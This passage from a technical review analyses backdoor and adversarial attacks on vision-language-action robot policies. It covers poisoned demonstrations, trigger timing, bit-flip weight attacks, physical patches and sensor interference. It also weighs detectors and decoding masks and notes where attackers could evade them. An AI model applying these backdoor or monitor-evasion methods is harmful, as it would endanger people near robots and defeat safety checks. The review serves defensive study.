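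Now suppose that the policy replans after every step and corrects a share $c$ of the deviation it sees, while the backdoor keeps adding 1 mm. The deviation follows

$$e_{n+1} = (1-c)\,e_n + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_n = \frac{\delta}{c}\big(1-(1-c)^n\big),$$

and can never exceed $\delta/c$.

| Steps | One chunk, no new image | Replanning, corrects 20% | Replanning, corrects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
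| 1 | 1 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 4 | 4 mm | 3.0 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 8 | 8 mm | 4.2 mm | 2.0 mm |
| 16 | 16 mm | 4.9 mm | 2.0 mm |

Replanning helps only if the policy still corrects its path when the trigger is in view. Backdoor training could also remove this correction, making $c$ zero, and the deviation would then grow as fast as it does within a chunk. In the experiments, the attack was clearly weaker when the robot replanned after every step than with chunks of four, and longer chunks strengthened it further until the effect leveled off.

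Xu, Shang and colleagues poisoned one demonstration per task, about 2% of the data. With the trigger, π0 and a smaller model called VLA-Adapter completed about 7% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 92% and 95% without it. They give the example of a 1 mm error per step adding up to 5 cm over 50 steps, but their experiments used a drift magnitude of 30 cm. The trigger appeared 15 cm from the object, half that distance, so the results don't show that a drift of a few centimeters would cause as many failures.

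Smooth drift is hard to notice, because the arm moves much as it would in an ordinary near miss.

An attacker would have to follow the robot's movements and introduce the trigger at the right moment, which is a practical obstacle. In the tests, a red dot appeared in the image when the hand came within 15 cm of the object. When the dot appeared at 5 cm, too few steps remained for the error to build up.

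### What the attacker needs

A backdoor attacker must be able to tamper with the training data, the training process or the stored weights, and to present the trigger. DropVLA, BackdoorVLA and SilentDrift need only poisoned demonstrations. Huang and colleagues' method also requires control of the fine-tuning, which a company that trains models for customers would have. *FlowHijack* extends backdoors to the flow-matching process, so models without action tokens can also be backdoored.

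A developer who records all demonstrations in-house and starts from a trustworthy model leaves such an attacker little opportunity. Many developers instead combine data from many sources, and Li and colleagues call this a supply-chain weakness in their survey of VLA safety. But the low poisoning rates can be misleading because they come from small fine-tuning datasets. One percent of 200 demonstrations is two, while one percent of the 970,000 episodes used to train OpenVLA is 9,700. A few bad recordings slipped into a large public collection would be a far smaller share of the data than the rates tested in these papers.

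Further training may not remove a backdoor from a model. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, Huang and colleagues' attack still succeeded in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no training data. It changes 68 bits in the model's stored weights so that the robot fails when it sees a red mug. Across two models and four suites, the attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases and lowered normal performance by at most 1.5 points. It only disrupts the task, and the attacker needs the model's exact parameters and a way to alter them in the robot's memory. Someone with that access may have simpler ways to sabotage the robot.

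A backdoor triggered by an ordinary object can also be set off by accident. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the robot's success rate stayed at 94% or higher with a green or blue mug but fell to between 65% and 83% with an orange one.

### Detecting a trigger while the robot runs

A user who cannot inspect the training data can still monitor the model during use. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small image region that makes the model's internal activity abnormal, then paints over it. This reduced the BadVLA attack's success rate from 100% to 7% on average. The method is designed for compact visual triggers and does not cover others, such as a color filter over the whole image.

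*TMT* (October 2026) addresses the harder problem of detecting a backdoor on tasks the detector has never seen. New tasks also produce unfamiliar images and movements, which a detector can easily mistake for an attack. TMT learns from trusted runs without a trigger and makes two checks at each prediction, either of which can raise an alarm. One compares the image and text features entering the language model with normal ones. The other predicts how these features should change from one layer of the network to the next and measures the error.

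The detector was trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. GoBA, listed in the table, is a backdoor that redirects the robot to a different goal when a particular object is present.

| Attack | Attacked runs detected (%) | Normal runs with a false alarm (%) | Average delay (predictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100 | 0.6 | 0 |
| GoBA | 83.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| DropVLA | 73.6 | 0 | 5.7 |

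TrustVLA also detected every BadVLA run in this comparison, but only 18% of GoBA runs and 0.4% of DropVLA runs. GoBA is hard to detect because each of its movements could belong to a legitimate task.

The delay for DropVLA may be too long to prevent damage. If the policy predicts eight actions at a time at 20 Hz, 5.7 predictions take about 2.3 seconds, and a dropped object would have landed well before then. Xu, Li and colleagues suggest checking the gripper command itself and delaying a release that doesn't fit the robot's state or the measured forces.

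TMT also works this well only after an earlier incident, because it chooses which layer transition to monitor after its first check has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. On new tasks, that first check alone detected only 15.2% of DropVLA runs, so a robot first attacked during an unfamiliar task would be much less protected than the figures in the table imply. With trusted runs from all the tasks, TMT detected every DropVLA run and 95.4% of GoBA runs.

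On a real arm running π0.5, TMT detected every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm. With 30 runs per task, the actual false-alarm rate could still be several percent. A much simpler detector that only checked the robot's state did equally well, so this test was probably easier than the simulation. None of the tests included drift within a chunk.

The same paper describes a way to repair a compromised model. A copy of the model learns to respond to images with the trigger the way the original responds to the same scenes without it. This raised task success with the trigger present from almost zero to 92–96%, and normal performance fell by at most 2.2 points. But the training requires pairs of images with and without the trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger is.

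## When a wrong command becomes dangerous contact

Whether a wrong command injures someone depends largely on what happens after the model outputs it. The same token can move an empty gripper through the air, knock over a cup or press a person's hand against a table. Most papers on attacks record only whether the robot completed its task, not what the arm touched or how hard.

### From the token to the contact

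Suppose an attack makes a VLA output bin 255 for x when the correct movement was a few millimeters. The physical size of the error depends on the bounds taken from the training data. Bin 255 might stand for 10 mm if developers fine-tuned the model on slow demonstrations, or 80 mm if they used fast ones.

The motion controller then turns the distance into joint movements. Limits on joint speed and torque may slow the arm, and a safety filter may shorten or block the step. But a limit that depends only on the arm's own state doesn't change when a person is within reach.

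If the arm hits something, the result depends on the arm's speed, mass and compliance (how readily it gives way), and on the object in the gripper. A force of 100 N spread over a 25 cm² gripper pad produces a pressure of 4 N/cm². The same force on a knife edge touching 1 mm² of skin produces 10,000 N/cm².

Standards limit both force and pressure in collisions between robots and people. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* calls these biomechanical limits the basis for designing workplaces that people share with moving robots. They come from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 incorporated.

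### How fast the largest step is

According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 also requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s or less. The function need not always be active, so a robot behind a fence may move faster.

The fastest movement a policy can command is its largest step per action multiplied by its control rate:

$$v_{\max} = \Delta_{\max} \times f.$$

If a tabletop arm moves at most 50 mm per action along each axis (an assumed value) and receives 20 actions per second, the usual rate in LIBERO, its highest commanded speed along one axis is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 m/s. This is four times the reduced speed of 0.25 m/s. An attack that forces the largest step along x, y and z together multiplies the speed by √3, to 1.73 m/s. The table compares this arm with the one described by Dong and colleagues.

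| Arm | Largest step | Actions per second | Commanded speed | Largest step that stays within 250 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed arm | 50 mm | 20 | 1.0 m/s | 12.5 mm |
| Assumed arm at OpenVLA's speed | 50 mm | 6 | 0.3 m/s | 41.7 mm |
| Arm of Dong and colleagues | 80 mm | 15 | 1.2 m/s | 16.7 mm |

(The last row is consistent by construction, because the 80 mm came from that arm's top speed.)

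The calculation assumes that the attack forces the extreme token several times in a row, that the controller spreads each step evenly over one control period, and that nothing downstream limits the speed. A real arm also needs time to accelerate. Covering 50 mm from rest in a twentieth of a second would take 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity, so the arm would probably lag behind its commands. At 10 m/s², it would pass the reduced speed of 250 mm/s after 25 milliseconds and 3 mm of travel, so one extreme token would be enough to exceed that limit. The arm would reach 1.0 m/s after two control periods.

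### How hard the arm would hit

A simple model treats the contact as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the impact. With contact stiffness $k$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{k\mu}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{body}}}.$$

This example assumes that the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 5 kg, a hand weighs 0.6 kg, and the contact compresses by 1 mm for every 25 N of force. These values are illustrative, and the model ignores any further push from the motors. If the hand lies against a table, it can't recoil, so $\mu$ equals the full 5 kg.

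| Speed | Hand free to move | Hand pinned against a table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 29 N | 88 N |
| 1.0 m/s | 116 N | 354 N |
| 1.73 m/s | 200 N | 612 N |

The permissible force depends on the part of the body. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 N as a single stand-in for the ISO/TS 15066 limits in simulations without people, and stresses that it is not a certification threshold. By that value, the reduced speed is acceptable in both columns, but 1.0 m/s is too fast for a pinned hand. ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice as much force in a brief contact as in a sustained one, so whether 354 N is acceptable also depends on whether the arm keeps pushing after the impact.

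A compliant controller helps mainly with that sustained push. It does less about the first impact, because the arm's mass is already moving.

### Why task failure says little about harm

A robot can complete its task and still do damage along the way. Fan and colleagues checked runs against eight safety conditions instead of measuring success alone. These included keeping contact forces below 200 N, moving no bystander object by more than 5 mm and avoiding collisions of the arm with itself. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO without any attack. Fifteen completed over 90% of their tasks, but 18% to 28% of those policies' runs violated at least one condition. In RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs violated at least one.

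Policies that completed more tasks were not reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7's task completion rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but only 72.0% of its runs were safe, compared with 77.4% of OpenVLA's. Many violations may be trivial, since nudging a bowl by 6 mm counts as one.

*PAC-ACT* (2026) reports contact forces, again without an attack. Over 50 runs, ACT, a policy trained by imitation, had a median peak force of 105.4 N, above the paper's safety threshold of 60 N. In one run it reached an unfamiliar state and pushed the robot's hand into a rigid table with a force of 8,452.5 N, the weight of about 860 kg. That figure probably reflects how a simulator handles rigid surfaces more than what a real arm could exert. The failure is still relevant to attacks because an adversarial image also puts a policy in a situation its training data did not cover. Further training with a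 penalty for excessive force reduced the mean contact force from 38.7 to 3.9 N.

### RedVLA: hazards from a changed scene

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) set out to cause dangerous behavior. They added or moved a single object in the scene and left the model, the camera and the instruction unchanged. In one scene a knife lies across the rim of the bowl the robot should pick up, and in another a wine bottle stands beside the arm's path.

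To choose where to put the object, the researchers recorded the robot doing the task undisturbed and marked where its hand traveled, where the gripper closed and where the hand moved up and down repeatedly. A person placed the object in one of these areas and checked that the task was still possible. An automatic search then shifted the object across the table, usually 1 cm at a time, toward the point where the hand had passed closest or the gripper had closed. The search stopped when the hazard occurred or after ten rounds. An attacker could run this search without access to the model's parameters, but would need access to the room and a chance to watch the robot repeatedly.

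The simulator counted a hazard when a predefined condition was met. Some conditions were single events, such as touching the wine bottle or grasping the knife. Others required repetition, such as knocking against a bowl more than three times, or a sequence, such as turning on a stove and putting a book on it.

The hazard occurred in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, with four other models in between. These averages weight ten hazard categories equally, although the categories range from 3 to 35 scenes. Weighting all 135 scenes equally gives rates of about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5. OpenVLA thus appears safer mostly because of a few scenes that require a sequence of steps, which it often failed to complete.

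Depending on the model, between 36% and 64% of all runs completed the task and also triggered the hazard. An attack study that counted only failed tasks would have recorded these runs as harmless.

Some disturbances sharply lowered task success but rarely led to hazards. In unaltered scenes, covering parts of the camera image with black rectangles lowered task success from 94.2% to 31.1%, yet a hazard occurred in only 3.8% of runs. Garbled, missing or wrong instructions more than halved the success rate and caused hazards in about 5% of runs. However, nobody had optimized these disturbances to do harm, and the scenes had no added knife or bottle for the robot to mishandle.

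Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms, running ten trials per task. In more than 80% of trials, the robots picked up a knife lying on the target object or knocked over cups in their path.

All of these hazards came from changes to the scene. The models received accurate images and correct instructions, and no attacker forced them to output particular tokens. The experiments show what an unprotected policy may do near a knife, but not that an attacker could cause the same behavior by manipulating the model's output.

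### Pressing without moving

In two of the simulated cases, a nearly still arm pressed with more than 100 N of force, about the weight of 10 kg. In one, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but the open bottom drawer was in the way. In the other, it had to push a plate to the front of the stove, but it stayed pressed against the tabletop over repeated attempts.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often such forces occurred. It is also unclear how the simulator scored the two cases. They present both as robot damage from accumulated contact, but the conditions they list for that category describe a knife or fork shut in a cabinet.

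Such a force can build up from ordinary commands. With the spring-like controller described earlier (2,000 N/m), suppose each action moves the target 5 mm on from the previous target while an obstacle blocks the hand. After ten actions the arm pushes with

$$F = 2000 \times 10 \times 0.005 = 100 \text{ N}.$$

If the controller adds each step to the previous target while the hand is blocked, ten 5 mm steps put the target 50 mm ahead of the hand and raise the force to 100 N. At 20 actions per second, this takes half a second. If the controller instead measures each step from the hand's actual position, the target never gets more than 5 mm ahead and the force stays at 10 N. An attacker would then have to force the largest step, 50 mm, repeatedly to reach 100 N.

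A stalled arm can therefore be dangerous while it satisfies every speed limit. Detecting the danger requires a measurement of force or motor torque.

Zhang and colleagues also built a safeguard, a small network that reads π0's internal activity and halts the robot when a hazard seems likely. It reduced the hazard rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks from its training data and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. Normal task success fell by 4 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Halting the robot before contact prevents the collision, but if the arm is already pushing, the force may remain, as it can after a no-op.

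### What the physical attacks measured

Researchers have also attacked real arms through their sensors and surroundings. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, optimized the surface pattern of a 3 cm-radius sphere and placed it in the workspace. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, printed a patch 18 cm wide. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, interfered with cameras and microphones using lasers, projected light, electromagnetic signals and ultrasound. The table shows some of their results on real arms.

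| Attack | Model | Success without attack | Success with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, five tasks | RDT | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Sphere, five tasks | π0 | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Patch, bottle into pot | OpenVLA | 72% | 12% |
| Patch, toy tiger between bowls | OpenVLA | 58% | 8% |
| Laser aimed at the camera | π0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic color stripes | π0 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Every figure is a rate of task success, and none of them counts collisions.

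With the sphere, success on the real robot fell by 25.6 and 31.8 percentage points. Yang and colleagues' discussion gives the drops as 81.4% and 82.2%, but those figures are the share of the simulated effect that remained on the real robot. In simulation, the robot's hand strayed from its normal path by an average of 19% to 27% of the distance between the path's start and end. On a 40 cm movement, 27% is about 11 cm, which could be harmless or could make the gripper hit someone's hand, depending on what is nearby.

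They report no trials with a plain sphere, so some of the effect may come from having an unfamiliar object in view. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) shows how large that effect can be in simulation. The researchers put a patch 25 cm wide under the object the robot had to handle. A random pattern lowered the success rate of a policy called FastWAM from 95.5% to 62.3%, and their best optimized pattern lowered it to 32.5%, so about half of the drop required no optimization. On a second policy, LaWAM, the random patch lowered the success rate by only about 7 points, while an optimized one lowered it by 57.

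"Partially observable" in the title of Wang and colleagues' paper means that the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a task. The attacker computes a patch from those frames and leaves it in place for the rest of the task. Tasks failed in 81.0% of simulated runs on average when the attacker used 30 frames, and in 58.7% with 10 frames. These rates include failures that would have happened without the patch.

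Computing the patch took 47 to 53 seconds on a data-center graphics card, but the longest LIBERO episode lasts 26 seconds at 20 actions per second. So an attacker would have to wait for the robot to repeat the task, even without counting the time needed to print the patch. Waiting for a repeat is realistic in a factory but less so in a home.

Lu and colleagues come closest to recording harm. They show photographs of an object that fell when the gripper opened, a collision, a wrong grasp and erratic movement, but they don't count how often each occurred. Their table shows large gaps between the simulated and real results, although they describe the two as closely aligned. When electromagnetic interference cut up the camera image, π0 completed 45% to 95% of simulated tasks at the strongest setting but none of ten on the real arm. Under projected light, it completed 77% to 98% in simulation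 and one in ten on the real arm. Simulation can therefore underestimate the effect of a physical attack as well as overestimate it. Lu and colleagues adapted the models to the real arm with only one hour of recordings, which may have made them more fragile there.

### Light, viewpoint and the arm's own movement

A printed pattern works only if the camera records it roughly as the attacker intended. Dim or colored light changes its colors, and an angled view compresses it. The arm can also block the pattern or turn a wrist camera away from it.

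Attackers prepare for changes in how the camera sees the pattern by varying its appearance while optimizing it. Yang and colleagues randomly changed the sphere's size, rotation, brightness and contrast. Liu, Lin and colleagues calculated how their patch would look from two cameras and hid the parts that objects or the arm would cover. These methods cover only the conditions the attacker thought of. None of the tests on real arms varied the lighting systematically, so its effect on these attacks is unknown.

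The effect of viewpoint is clearer. In simulation, the sphere lowered success by 31 to 40 percentage points when it was visible to all three cameras, 25 to 31 when visible to two and 14 to 19 when visible to one. It lowered success more when visible only to the wrist cameras than when visible only to the overhead camera. A larger sphere, with a 5 cm radius, was less effective because it often extended past the edge of the image as the arm moved. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by mounting their patch on a rigid support facing an overhead camera. The earlier patch trials on a UR10e arm also used a single fixed camera.

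An attacker can use electromagnetic signals to interfere with a camera's data connection without showing the camera any pattern, but needs suitable equipment close to the robot. An attacker using a laser has to keep it on the lens, which is harder if the camera is mounted on a moving wrist.

When an attack works only some of the time, the policy can use the clean images in between to correct its path. These corrections protect the task better than they protect people, because the robot can still complete the task if it recovers before time runs out, but it can hit someone before it corrects its path. At 1.0 m/s, the arm in the worked example moves 10 cm in a tenth of a second.

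### Contact force under attack

No published study seems to have measured contact force during a deliberate attack on a VLA's action outputs. The SABER experiments counted excessive forces, but only as part of a combined total of violations. RedVLA used a force threshold but changed the scene rather than the action outputs. *PAC-ACT* recorded forces, but without an attacker.

Liu and colleagues' study on stopping safely includes a backdoored policy that makes the robot put a box where the attacker chose. They counted physical incidents, such as an object falling more than 10 cm, or a bystander object moving more than 5 cm or tilting more than 45 degrees. These measures are more informative than task success, but a gripper that squeezes a hand without dropping or moving anything would not register.

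Researchers could use existing technology to test directly whether the attack makes the robot more dangerous or only less useful. They could fit a force sensor to the arm's wrist, put an instrumented dummy hand on the table, and run the robot from the same starting positions with an optimized patch, a random patch and no patch, recording the peak force and its duration each time.

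## Restricting which action tokens a model may output

A developer can block some stops and dangerous movements before they reach the motors by limiting which tokens a VLA may choose. This technique, called constrained decoding, does not require retraining the model. Before the model chooses each token, the software checks every entry in the vocabulary against a set of rules and sets the probability of forbidden entries to zero. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) uses constrained decoding to make language models write correct calls to web services, and describes the result of this check as a mask of zeros and ones.

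Researchers built most of the restrictions below to make robots more reliable. None of the four main methods was published with a test against an attacker, so their effect on an attack can only be inferred from their design.

### Where the probability of a forbidden token goes

If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the software rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines the procedure this way for software agents:

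$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \;\text{ for } v \in A, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a robot's vocabulary has only four tokens, and an attacker's image makes the model assign 90% probability to the stop token. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | Clean image | Clean image, "stop" masked | Attacked image | Attacked image, "stop" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
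| Forward | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Back | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| No movement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Stop | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The mask changes almost nothing on the clean image. On the attacked image, it makes each remaining token ten times as probable, but the most probable one is now "no movement", so the robot still does not move. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the robot also moves backward in one step out of ten, up from one in a hundred. The mask only moves the attacked model's second most probable token into first place; it does not restore the prediction for the clean image. An attacker who knows about the mask can therefore optimize the image to control which token takes first place.

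Many masks enforce only the form of the output. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes a model that writes robot actions as ordinary numbers. Its mask rejects spaces, words, misplaced separators, missing signs and malformed decimals, and leaves the relative probabilities of all valid tokens unchanged. This mask would stop an attack that makes the model write prose, but not one that turns +0.80 into −0.80, because both numbers are well formed. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns of a similar problem in software, where misuse of its technique could produce valid but malicious database queries.

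Correct syntax alone does little to make a plan work, even without an attacker. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on planning 100 household tasks. Without constraints, it completed no tasks and only 1% of its plans ran to the end. Masking tokens that would break the syntax changed neither figure. When the software also enforced conditions such as opening the dishwasher before loading it, the model completed 47 tasks and every plan ran to the end. These conditions depend on a description of the scene, so if an attacker can falsify that description, a plan may meet every condition and still do damage.

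### Fixing the length and masking the stop token

*ReAT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tokenizer that builds a chunk of 32 actions in steps. The decoder starts with all zeros. The first token turns these into a rough movement, and each further token revises the whole chunk. The developer chooses the number of tokens, up to eight, and the software masks the start and stop symbols, so the model can neither end a chunk early nor generate extra tokens.

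This prevents attackers from triggering the end-of-sequence token early, as the FreezeVLA images probably did with π0-FAST, or suppressing it to cause delay. Tests by Zhan and colleagues with shorter sequences suggest how much damage an early end could otherwise do. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on LIBERO-10.

| Tokenizer | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
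| ReAT | 36.2 | 66.4 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| ReAT, trained only on full sequences | 0.04 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 70.8 |
| OAT | 33.8 | 51.0 | 24.1 | 61.5 |

The two versions of ReAT perform almost equally well with all eight tokens. If an attacker could end the sequence after four, one version would still complete most tasks and the other almost none. OAT does worse with six tokens than with two because its training included sequences cut to one, two, four or eight tokens, but never six. A model that can decode shortened sequences may therefore still perform poorly at particular lengths, and requiring a fixed length removes that weakness.

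ReAT also limits the size of each action to the range found in the training data and to the controller's bounds. Zhan and colleagues point out that such bounds do not guarantee safe motion. Eight valid tokens can probably also encode a chunk with almost no movement. If so, an attacker could still freeze the robot by changing only the attack's target.

Masking the stop symbol does ReAT little harm, because the symbol only marks the end of a chunk. The policy mainly loses flexibility, since a simple movement takes as many tokens as a complicated one. Predicting eight tokens takes about 24 milliseconds and predicting two takes 9, but a policy can't yet choose the shorter prediction when it would be enough. Zhan and colleagues leave learned stopping to future work.

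In other models, the stop token has a purpose. "Terminate" ends the episode in RT-1 and RT-2, and VITA-E's halt token is meant for emergencies. Masking these tokens would prevent an attacker from triggering them, but the model could no longer use them to signal that a task is finished or to stop when a hand enters the workspace. The robot would need a way to stop that doesn't depend on the policy's output.

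A developer could instead mask "terminate" only during the first part of an episode, since a premature stop does the most damage then. But this would have given the navigation agent HAMT little protection, because the attack worked best when the premature stop came close to the normal end of a route.

Masking no-ops as well would interfere with normal operation. Even when it isn't under attack, OpenVLA outputs no movement in a quarter of its steps, and some of those pauses may be necessary. An attacker could also get around the mask by using the neighboring bins, which move the arm by less than a millimeter in the earlier example.

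### Tokenizers that turn every sequence into motion

The OAT tokenizer of Liu and colleagues places the restriction in the decoder, so the model can choose any action token. Each token represents four numbers, which can take 8, 5, 5 and 5 different values respectively, giving 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 tokens. Each chunk has eight tokens, so there are $1000^8 = 10^{24}$ possible sequences, all of which can be decoded.

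An attacker therefore can't stall the robot with undecodable output, as they could with FAST, whose tokens expand to varying numbers of coefficients. To measure how often this happens without an attack, Zhan and colleagues trained a small FAST policy on recordings of a real arm stacking buckets and had it predict 300 action chunks for recordings it had not seen. 251 of the 300 sequences had the wrong number of coefficients when the policy always chose the most probable token, and 263 did when it sampled from the ten most probable. All 300 sequences encoded directly from the demonstrations decoded correctly, so the errors came from the policy, not the encoding. The policy had only four layers and 90 training demonstrations, and large pretrained models with FAST do far better.

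A mask could close this gap in FAST. The software would count the coefficients, forbid any token that would push the count past the required total, and forbid the end token until the count reaches that total. But the mask would check only the count, so in the earlier example, where a wrong first token puts the value for height into the slot for forward motion, the arm would still move 40 mm forward.

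A decoder that accepts every token sequence also accepts harmful ones. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji et al., 2026) distinguishes three cases. If the policy predicts exactly the tokens that encode the demonstrated action, the only error is the tokenizer's inaccuracy. If it predicts the tokens of a similar action that also suits the situation, the error stays moderate. For any other sequence, the usual training does not limit the error. The tokenizer learns to reproduce demonstrated actions and the policy learns to predict their tokens, but neither learns what should happen when the tokens are wrong.

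In Chen and colleagues' tests, at least 96% of the predicted token sequences differed from the encoded demonstration, excluding two tokenizers that failed. Many of the policies still worked well, so most of these differences must be fairly harmless, but an attacker would search for the harmful ones.

Li and colleagues' comparison of three models gives no evidence that a model is better protected against attacks when every possible output can be decoded. OpenVLA, whose bins decode in every combination, was the most vulnerable. π0-FAST, the only one of the three whose output can fail to decode, was the most robust.

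OAT loses accuracy by using a compact code. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, OAT's mean squared error in reproducing demonstrated actions was about ten times that of FAST. The larger error evidently mattered little for the tasks tested, because the policy with OAT completed 61.5% of them and the policy with FAST completed 21.0%.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make wrong tokens less harmful. While training the tokenizer, they replaced some tokens with similar ones and required the decoder to still reproduce the original action. This reduced the largest errors among the wrong sequences a policy produced. Together with a second change that made tokens easier to predict, it raised average task success by 10 to 11 percentage points in simulation and by 37 points on a real arm. But the replacements were random, and an attacker would look for the most damaging ones, so the benefit under attack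 could be much smaller.

### Allowing only sequences from the training data

A stricter rule allows only token sequences that encode a demonstrated action chunk. The software stores these sequences in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two of them diverge. If the training data contain only (3, 7, 2) and (3, 9, 4), then after token 3 the model may output either 7 or 9, and after 3 and 9 it must output 4.

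Chen and colleagues tested this rule with 22 tokenizers on three simulated tasks, or 66 combinations, to find out whether unfamiliar sequences cause failures. The rule lowered task success in 53 combinations, raised it in 11 and made no difference in 2, where the tokenizers had failed and success was zero with or without the rule. The average loss was 19.7 percentage points for moving a can, 14.7 for lifting a cube and 17.6 for fitting a square nut onto a peg. The predicted actions also moved further from the demonstrated ones in 64 of the 66 combinations.

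Unfamiliar sequences were therefore often better than the familiar ones that replaced them. Suppose the right movement is (3, 8, 4), which decodes well but never occurs in the demonstrations. After token 3, the tree allows only 7 and 9. If the model assigns 7 a slightly higher probability, it must output (3, 7, 2), even though (3, 9, 4) might have been much closer to the right movement.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of masks that check only the next token. Their method weights each token by its estimated likelihood of leading to a complete sequence that follows the rules. Such lookahead might recover some of the lost success, but Chen and colleagues did not try it with the prefix tree.

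With simple binning, the tree would leave the model very little choice. In one dataset, Chen and colleagues found 179,622 different sequences of 56 tokens, and the first eight tokens were enough to tell all but two of them apart. After that, the model would almost always have to replay a recorded movement to the end of the chunk.

The tree would stop an attacker from forcing a movement that nobody demonstrated, such as a full-speed swing when every demonstration was slow. It would still allow any demonstrated movement at the wrong moment. Almost every recording of a robot putting something down includes a chunk that opens the gripper, and the same chunk drops the object if it comes two seconds early. Pauses in the recordings would also let an attacker freeze the robot. The tree would not protect against poisoned demonstrations, because the developer would build it from training data that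 includes the attacker's movements.

### Enforcing a rule about where the robot may go

The restrictions above don't take the robot's surroundings into account. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) enforces rules such as "never enter the bedroom" or "reach the charger within 150 steps". It expresses them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Software can calculate whether a robot's path satisfies such a rule, and by what margin.

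Their method needs a backup policy, which knows nothing about the user's instruction and only tries to satisfy the rule. At every step, the software simulates each action $a$ the robot could take, followed by the backup policy. It sets $J(a)=1$ if the resulting path satisfies the rule and $J(a)=0$ if it doesn't. It then looks for new action probabilities $\pi$ that are as close as possible to the model's own probabilities $p$ and give no weight to actions with $J(a)=0$:

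$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,J(a) = 1.$$

The sum being minimized is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Let $Z$ be the total probability that the model gave to the allowed actions. For any $\pi$ that satisfies the constraint, the divergence equals

$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = D(\pi \,\|\, p/Z) - \log Z,$$

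where $p/Z$ stands for the model's probabilities restricted to the allowed actions and rescaled. The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = p/Z$. The solution is therefore the same as in the four-token example: set the forbidden actions to zero and rescale the rest.

The remaining term, $-\log Z$, measures how far the rule forces the robot away from the model's prediction. In the four-token example it is 0.02 for the clean image and 2.3 for the attacked one. A developer could record this value and investigate when it rises, although a legitimate conflict between the rule and the user's instruction would raise it too.

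Yüksel and Aksaray tested the method in simulated homes with three navigation models. The robot had to find a laptop, and the rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps without entering two forbidden ones. They compared two methods of training the backup policy, Funnel and TGPO. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs in which the robot found the laptop.

| Method | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
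|---|---|---|---|
| No rule enforced | 81.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule enforced, Funnel | 71.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Rule enforced, TGPO | 59.0 | 85.0 | 95.5 |

The robot satisfied the rule in every run with enforcement and in no run without it. The failures without enforcement are weak evidence of how often an unrestricted robot enters a forbidden region, because the rule also requires visiting three regions. A robot looking for a laptop has no reason to visit those, so it would fail even if it never entered a forbidden region.

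Performance fell most for SPOC, the only one of the three models trained purely by imitation. Yüksel and Aksaray note that such models struggle in situations their demonstrations didn't cover, and the rule can push a robot into such situations. Most VLAs also learn by imitation, so their performance might fall by a similar amount.

The rule prevents an attacker from causing any action that the simulation predicts will break it, whatever the camera image makes the model prefer. Inside the permitted area, the attacker can still send the robot the wrong way or make it collide with something the rule doesn't mention. The attacker may also be able to end the task, because the program accepts the model's end token as a sign that the task is complete. The backup policy then takes over until the rule is satisfied, so the robot might drive to its charger and stay there without having looked for the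 laptop.

### When the robot is wrong about its position

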